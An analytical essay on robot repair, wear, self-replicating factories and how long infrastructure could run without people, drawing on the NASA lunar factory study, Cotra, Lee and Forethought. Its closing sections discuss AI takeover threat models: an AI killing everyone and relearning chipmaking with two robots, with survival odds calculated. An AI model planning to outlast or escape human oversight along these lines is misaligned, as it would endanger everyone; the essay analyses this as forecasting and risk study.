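In the summer of 1980, a NASA group studying how to make every part without outside help designed an automated lunar factory that could copy itself (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and turn lunar soil into 100 tons of its own components every year.

The group called the central problem closure. To test for parts closure, an engineer imagines taking the factory apart and checks whether the factory could make every piece. Each piece it can't make requires another machine, which may contain more pieces the factory can't make. The parts list stays finite only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. If the average is 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 2,000. If it is 0.9, the list grows to 10,000.

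Closure also has three levels. The factory has to be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A plant that could build every actuator in the illustrative fleet, but only 1,000 a year, would reach the first level and still let the fleet run down.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. Freitas and Gilbreath call the rest "vitamin parts" and suggest microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. These parts are light but essential, so a factory might make 96% of a robot's mass and still depend on Earth for the parts that let the robot move and compute.

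The last few percent also require the most processing. The group calculated that the factory could get more than 90% of the raw materials it needed by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% took between 45 and almost 3,000 kilograms, depending on how many chemical elements the design used. The group concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might make more sense. For a data center on Earth, the equivalent would be to make frames and gears on site and buy the chips.

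The group considered repair only in outline. An appendix, *LMF Assembly Sector*, assigns four one-ton mobile robots to assemble and repair a factory with about a million parts. The number comes mainly from a starship design that allowed one repair robot per 100 tons per century, with extra robots added for caution. If each part lasted 100 years on average, the factory would have 10,000 failures a year, or about seven per robot per day, on top of the assembly work. The appendix rightly treats these robots as a major unsolved research problem.

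It also cites a 1974 Japanese plan for factories that would need people only for maintenance by 1980 to 1985, and would automate maintenance between 2000 and 2005. Even with that 20-year gap, the plan was too optimistic, since people still repair the machines at FANUC's highly automated factories.

Another appendix, *Issues And Concepts For Further Consideration*, raises the possibility that self-repair is harder than self-reproduction. Repair may require analyzing an unfamiliar fault, while much of reproduction follows fixed instructions. If so, a fleet might do better to build new robots than to fix old ones.

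### Replacing robots instead of repairing them

Suppose a new robot costs P and lasts L years, while a repair costs R and keeps the old robot in service for another T years. If both robots need the same routine upkeep in the meantime, repair is cheaper when

R < P × T / L

For a $50,000 robot that lasts five years, each year of service is worth $10,000. A $2,000 elbow exchange is clearly worthwhile if it gives a two-year-old robot its remaining three years, but spending $15,000 to straighten the frame of a robot with one year left is not. These prices are assumptions, though the robot's price is within the $30,000 to $150,000 range that Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives for current humanoids.

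Cheap robots are often not worth repairing. Entry-level four-legged robots now cost about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière. If one lasts three years, a repair that adds a year is worth at most $533, and diagnosis, a new actuator and a few hours' work could cost more than that. Falling prices and better new models also make replacement more attractive.

When parts are scarce, operators choosing between repair and replacement have to consider how many parts each uses, as well as price. If the illustrative fleet scrapped a robot at every joint failure, it would need 1,200 new robots a year to keep 200 working. Those robots would contain 24,000 actuators, 20 times as many as repair would use. Replacement makes more sense for robots that seldom fail. If a whole robot averaged 20,000 hours between failures, the fleet would need 60 new robots a year, containing 1,200 actuators, as many as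 repair uses at the original failure rate.

Replacing lost robots works especially well when their good joints are salvaged for repairs. With 95% repair coverage, the illustrative fleet repairs 1,140 joint failures a year and loses 60 robots. If each lost robot has 19 good joints, salvage yields 60 × 19 = 1,140 actuators, enough for all the repairs. Sixty new robots a year would then maintain the fleet without a separate supply of actuators. In practice, the fleet would need somewhat more new robots, because the salvaged joints would already have some wear.

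### How wear slows growth

If robots and factories can build more of themselves, some of their output has to replace what wears out. Suppose a population would double every D years if nothing wore out, and each machine lasts L years on average. With a constant rate of loss,

Net growth rate = ln 2 / D − 1/L

For a one-year doubling time and a three-year life, the rate is 0.693 − 0.333 = 0.36 a year, so the real doubling time is 0.693 / 0.36, or about 1.9 years. The table gives the result for other values.

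| Doubling time without wear | 2-year life | 3-year life | 5-year life | 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 1 year | 3.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | Shrinks | 52 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |

Losses from wear compound over time. Freitas and Gilbreath's table of simple exponential growth has one factory becoming 512 in nine years, with no allowance for wear. If machines lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, there would be only about 25 factories.

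The effect of wear also depends on when machines fail. If every machine lasted exactly three years, instead of failing at a constant rate, the one-year doubling time would lengthen to only about 1.2 years, because most machines in a fast-growing population are younger than three years. Real robots would probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used two methods to estimate that self-replicating robots could initially double in number in about a year. This estimate needs to be corrected for wear only if the group hasn't already subtracted it.

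The first estimate compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year, $2.6 trillion, with the value of its buildings and equipment, $5.4 trillion (Forethought misprints both figures as billions). This suggests a doubling time of about two years. Forethought then shortens this to about a year or less, because AI systems could run the factories more productively. Forethought doesn't deduct the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, which value added normally includes.

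The second method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. Forethought raises this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then lowers it to a year or less because AI would replace expensive human planning and management. Forethought doesn't deduct the cost of repairs, spare parts or a replacement when the robot wears out.

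Neither method subtracts wear, so the correction applies, but 1.9 years is probably too long. That figure is based on everything wearing out in three years, while much of the equipment would be buildings and machine tools that last far longer. With an average life of ten years, the doubling time would be 1.2 years. Forethought's first method also leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time. If new factories started producing immediately, equipment that made new equipment worth as much as itself every year would double in about eight months instead of a year.

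Forethought also notes that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. This doubling time doesn't need the correction because it is based on the number of existing robots, which already excludes scrapped ones.

Wear would matter much more if growth were slower. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and one version of its appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years". If a population of machines would double in two years without wear, it would take 52 years to double if each machine lasted three years, and less than five years if each lasted five.

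## Whether robot upkeep comes before or after the other stages

Robots need factories for their parts, and factories need robots, so the stages of infrastructure autonomy can't simply follow one another. "Order" can also mean two things. The required order separates the work machines must already be able to do on the day people stop, if the infrastructure is to survive, from the work that can wait. The commercial order is the order in which companies automate work for financial reasons. The two can differ because a company loses nothing by leaving its robot workshop to people for decades, as long as they keep coming to work.

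### The case for robot upkeep first

All the other stages depend on working robots, whether to change servers, service transformers or run a bearing factory, so they stop if the robots break down. Under the illustrative assumptions, a fleet without repairs loses half its robots in six weeks, so a data center that relies on human technicians to repair its robots isn't autonomous.

Growth also gives companies a reason to automate robot upkeep early. If 10 million humanoids were at work and each technician looked after 19 of them, the more favorable of the two estimates for Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, companies would need about 530,000 technicians. If the number of robots then doubled every year, they would need 4.2 million technicians three years later. Few countries could train people that fast, whereas the number of repair robots would grow along with the fleet.

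Robots are also good machines for other robots to practice repairs on. The company chooses the design, knows where every screw is and has a steady supply of broken units. A robot that has learned to replace another robot's wrist probably has many of the skills needed to replace a pump.

This account of the required order is mostly right, but an operator can postpone the need for upkeep by storing extra robots. Suppose 20 of the 200 robots in the example do all the work while the other 180 are switched off. The 20 would have 120 joint failures a year, so without any repairs the reserve would last 18 months. If the robots could fix 95% of failures, the reserve would in theory last 30 years, but the stored batteries and grease would fail long before then.

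### The case for leaving it until late

Technicians are cheap to hire and can adapt to unusual faults, each of which is a new problem for a robot. In the *Asterisk* conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor, unloading a self-driving truck, and repairing the robot when it breaks. He suspects that chip factories already work this way, with machines doing most routine tasks and people staying on because the machines sometimes need fixing.

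Wage costs support him. At 95% repair coverage, the illustrative fleet leaves 60 failures a year for people to repair. If each takes a technician eight hours at Shreveport's starting wage of $24.45, labor costs about $11,700 a year. At 99% coverage, that falls to about $2,300, or $12 per robot. Going from 95% to 99% would save an employer about $9,400 a year, and it would make a fleet without people last five times as long. Employers therefore have the least reason to automate the repairs that determine how long a fleet could survive alone.

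Cotra instead predicts, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate as soon as AI systems can handle every part of their own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This is persuasive for chip factories, whose output is scarce and valuable, but much less so for a repair that costs $12 per robot.

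The disagreement depends on how robots learn repairs. If engineers have to develop each rare repair separately, nobody will pay to automate the last few dozen. If a general-purpose robot can read the manual, try the repair and learn from its mistakes, automating them will cost almost nothing extra, and companies will do it without planning to. In places that technicians can hardly reach, such as orbit or the inside of a fusion reactor, operators have good reason to pay to automate the difficult repairs either way.

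### The forecasts

Besides her ten-year forecast, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee's main example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robot, a box on wheels. Six years before the conversation, it seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects the reason is thin margins combined with the cost of making the robots reliable, repairing them and paying people to maintain them. But he admits he can't say exactly what held them back, so the example is better evidence that robots spread slowly than that repair is the reason.

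Lee's argument is stronger when he separates production from durability. Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that humanoids were good enough and their production doubled every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but no such curve predicts when a robot will stop wearing out an elbow motor in a week. He compares this with Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Progress in repair coverage may well be just as hard to predict, since getting from 95% to 99% means solving four fifths of the faults that every earlier attempt failed to fix.

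Cotra considers cognition the larger bottleneck because humanoids have adequate or nearly adequate bodies but poor brains. Robot upkeep partly supports her view, since better diagnosis and planning raise repair coverage, which can help a fleet survive as much as more durable parts do. A better controller could also move the robot more gently, and a gear lasts twice as long if its average torque falls by 21%, according to Harmonic Drive's formula. But intelligence can't give a hand the sensors it needs to feel a crossed thread, and Lee points out that a robot's cut finger doesn't heal as a person's does.

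Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that two weeks after an interview with Cotra appeared in February 2026, she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. That is a reason to move the cognitive part of her forecast earlier, but it isn't evidence about how long gears last.

### Robots that break every week

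Lee concedes that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, they could get by with robots that broke down once a week by continually repairing or replacing them.

At 6,000 operating hours a year, a weekly breakdown means an MTBF of about 115 hours. With ten robot-hours per repair and 95% coverage, the robots would spend only about 8% of their time on repairs, so Lee is right that they could keep up with the work. The fleet would still need 2,600 replacement robots a year, which is more than its total size. Replacing every broken robot instead of repairing it would take 52,000 a year, above the pace of world shipments in the first half of 2026.

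A thousand such robots could be kept in service, then, if factories kept running. Ten million would need 26 million new robots a year at the same coverage, but the world's current output of reducers could support only about 500,000. Lee doesn't believe a thousand would be enough, because the work is scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. He thinks a society in which AI systems directed people through earpieces would need tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people, though she would like someone to map the whole chain and count them.

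Scale therefore matters as much as durability. A single data center could operate with robots too fragile to sustain a whole economy, but it would depend on the wider economy for replacements.

### Data-center robots in late 2026

In 2024, Hong and colleagues at Microsoft were exploring robots between Levels 2 and 3 of their scale, which runs from manual repair at Level 0 to full automation at Level 4. They said the basic robotics for Levels 1 and 2 was challenging and was their current focus. They expected moving from Level 2 to Levels 3 and 4 to be easier than reaching Level 2, but Lee's example of Waymo suggests it would be harder.

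Two years later, the public examples are still mostly at Level 2, where robots do specialized tasks under supervision. TechRepublic reports that, besides the cabling robots in Iowa, Meta is testing an arm that switches servers off and on, as well as machines in Ohio that reseat components. One Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and its inventory robots can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, sees many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution."

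The research is further ahead. *CRAFT*, the web page of Microsoft's data-center robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The robot finds each port by feel. In another experiment, one arm parts the cables with a tool like a chopstick while a second arm plugs a transceiver into the gap. The page reports a high success rate for the connectors but gives no number. Exchanging a robot's elbow takes the same skills, so robots may learn much of what they need to repair each other from data-center work. That makes it more likely that server repair will become commercial first, with module exchange on robots soon after.

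Hong and colleagues don't say who would repair the robots, even at Level 4, where people could still be on site to provide oversight but not in the server halls.

The paper also underestimates the cost of robot labor. It suggests that robots could use quiet periods for preventive work, such as reseating every transceiver on a switch that has had several faults, "at little to no additional cost." But each hour of movement wears the robot, and at an MTBF of 1,000 hours, every extra 1,000 hours of preventive work brings one more joint failure. The work may still be worthwhile, since one bad link can take many GPUs offline.

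Hong and colleagues doubt that humanoids suit most data-center tasks and prefer small robots built for particular jobs. Lee will take it as a sign that people remain essential if humanoids stay rare. He could be wrong about data centers, because specialized machines might do nearly all the work there without humanoids. Those machines would be harder to maintain without people, though, if each kind needed different spare parts and repair skills.

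### How long each part could run alone

The required order depends on how soon each part of the system would fail if people stopped maintaining it. Nobody has tested how long a national power grid would last. Informal guesses range from days to a couple of weeks, because operators must match supply to demand and many plants need regular fuel deliveries. The table compares these guesses with the half-lives from the survival model, which assumes 6,000 operating hours a year and, in this case, an MTBF of 1,000 hours.

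| Part of the system | How long it might last | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid without operators | Days to weeks | Informal guesses |
| Half the robots, no repairs | 6 weeks | Survival model |
| Half the robots, 95% repair coverage | 2.3 years | Survival model |
| GPUs | 5 to 7 years | AI Impacts |
| Half the robots, 99% repair coverage | 11.6 years | Survival model |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years | Typical design life |

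The figure for GPUs comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Others argue that a GPU would last for decades if kept cool and clean. Either way, a data center would need repairs long before the average GPU wore out. With a mean life of six years and chips of mixed ages, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have to replace four or five a day. A stockpile could supply the replacements for a long time before the site needed a chip factory, but it would need people or robots to install them from the first day.

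Suppose that half the robots must outlast some other part of the system, which lasts T years. The half-life formula then gives the repair coverage they need:

c = 1 − (m × ln 2) / (H × T)

Here m is the MTBF and H the operating hours per year, as before. The results for GPUs that last six years and solar panels that last thirty are:

| MTBF of the robot (hours) | Coverage needed to outlast GPUs | Coverage needed to outlast solar panels |
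|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| 2,000 | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| 5,000 | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| 20,000 | 61.5% | 92.3% |

Below the values in the middle column, the robots run down before the chips, so robot upkeep is more urgent than chip production. Above those values, chip production is more urgent. If humanoids met Beijing's 2,000-hour target, robot upkeep would still be more urgent unless a fleet could fix more than 96% of its failures. No published evidence suggests that robots can come close to that today.

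The order of power and robots is harder to reverse. Even without repairs, about 159 of the 200 illustrative robots would still work after two weeks, by which time an unattended grid might have collapsed. Only a fleet with an MTBF below about 330 hours would lose half its robots in those two weeks. At Lee's rate of weekly breakdowns, half would fail in five days. If the MTBF is above that 330-hour threshold, power has to come first, and robots must be ready to run the grid or a separate supply as soon as people stop.

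All these results change if the robots work less. Replacing a GPU might take one robot-hour. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,700 robot-hours a year, during which the robots would have fewer than two joint failures. Cables, pumps and power equipment would add more hours. If nothing aged while idle, a robot that worked 600 hours a year instead of 6,000 would wear out a tenth as fast, and half of such a fleet would last 14 months with no repairs and 23 years with 95% coverage. A quiet data center could therefore put off robot upkeep much longer than a busy warehouse.

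In a later post, Planned Obsolescence defines "adequacy" as the first point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. Cotra expects that point to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand the work over to machines that could barely do it. With a robot fleet, operators could also make the opposite mistake, because a short trial could easily give them too much confidence. With 95% coverage and no people, the illustrative fleet would look almost independent after a month, with 195 of its 200 robots left, but it would have only 45 after five years.

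### Different deadlines for modules, components and parts

Robot upkeep is too broad to have one place in the order of stages. A busy fleet needs module exchange within weeks of losing its technicians. Robots already change their own batteries, and companies have a reason to automate module exchange early because it is the easiest level of upkeep to automate and the one that returns robots to work fastest.

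Component repair can wait as long as the spare modules last. Every 1,200 stored actuators give the illustrative fleet about one more year, up to a limit of about five years. By then the stored actuators need new grease, and regreasing them is component repair, so that stage has to be ready however many spares the operator buys. Companies may well take longer than five years to automate it, since they can ship broken actuators to a workshop staffed by people.

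Parts manufacture has a later deadline, just under ten years on the earlier assumptions. Batteries set this deadline because they age much faster in storage than chips do. The data center needs new chips sooner than its robots do, because its GPUs wear out and there are far more of them. A fleet that could make its own bearings and batteries would gain little from waiting for chip production, but would eventually need it.

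Plans for industry on the Moon put electronics last for similar reasons. One plan, which Jack Clark summarizes, builds up manufacturing over six generations in a few decades. It starts with gases, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth generation makes all its electronics locally. On Earth the electronics industry already exists, so companies could automate chip factories before bearing factories. The lunar sequence is better evidence about which industries are hard to build from nothing than about which will lose their human workers first.

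Forethought expects physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to run more slowly. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year and robot technology every one to four years. The feedback loop also takes longer when robots make robots than when AI systems improve AI systems. If that is right, fleets will be able to diagnose nearly all their own faults some time before they can fix them, and Lee's bottleneck will replace Cotra's.

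Cotra's later forecast has a similar sequence. In it, AI systems first take over AI research, then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she writes, running the whole supply chain for chips and power without people would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots. Building enough robots includes replacing the ones that wear out.

### Countless breakable parts

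AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. The power grid depends on people to make and replace the countless parts that break, and GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and they pass it on through apprenticeship. Lee makes the same point about chip factories, and thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart them.

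The number of parts matters because small risks add up. If a site depends on 1,000 kinds of part, and each has a 99.9% chance of staying in supply for a year, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. At 99.99% each, it rises to 90%. But this assumes that every part is essential and has no substitute. A robot can use a different screw, bypass a dead sensor or take a pump from another building. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it overstates the difficulties by overlooking partial fixes like these. The complaint is fair for repair but less convincing for chips, because improvised substitutes for them are much harder to find.

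AI Impacts makes a better argument, which is that an AI system couldn't be confident of maintaining its supply chain until it had done so, and that people would notice an AI system running chip factories much more easily than they would detect deception. Robot upkeep, however, could be tested in the ordinary course of business. If companies automate their robot workshops to save money, they will carry out the tests themselves and publish the results. The last few percent of repairs would remain untested as long as technicians were available to do them.

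### Starting again with two robots

Some people reply that an AI system wouldn't need the grid or the factories at first. In their thought experiment, everyone dies, leaving one highly capable AI system on a chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the system, and they build more robots from scrap. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The growing population then has decades to relearn how to make chips, perhaps by slow methods that would never be profitable in a human economy.

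The reply matters most if AI advances suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes scenarios in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. Companies would not have had time to automate any of the physical stages by then.

The solar panel deals with the most urgent problem, the collapse of the grid. Spare parts wouldn't run out soon either. The 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 would contain 440,000 actuators if each had 20 joints. On paper, that is more than 350 years of replacements for the illustrative fleet, although the joints come from many makers and their grease would age. Running such an AI system on a single chip is a bigger assumption, since today's leading models need many.

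Two robots are also very few. Suppose they have the illustrative MTBF of 1,000 hours, take ten hours per repair and can fix 95% of faults. The pair would last about a year and a half on average before either an unfixable fault left one robot with no other robot to repair it, or the second robot failed during a repair. There is a 16% chance that this would happen within the first three months. Starting in many places at once would help a great deal. Each pair has about a 30% chance of lasting 20 months, so with ten independent pairs, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

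To keep their numbers up, two such robots would have to build a new one every 20 months. That doesn't sound difficult for a very capable AI system with a city full of scrap, but robots built from scrap would probably be worse. If they had an MTBF of 250 hours and could fix 90% of faults, a pair would have to build a new robot about every 11 weeks. At 100 hours and 80%, each robot would break down more than once a week, and the pair would have to build a new one every two weeks.
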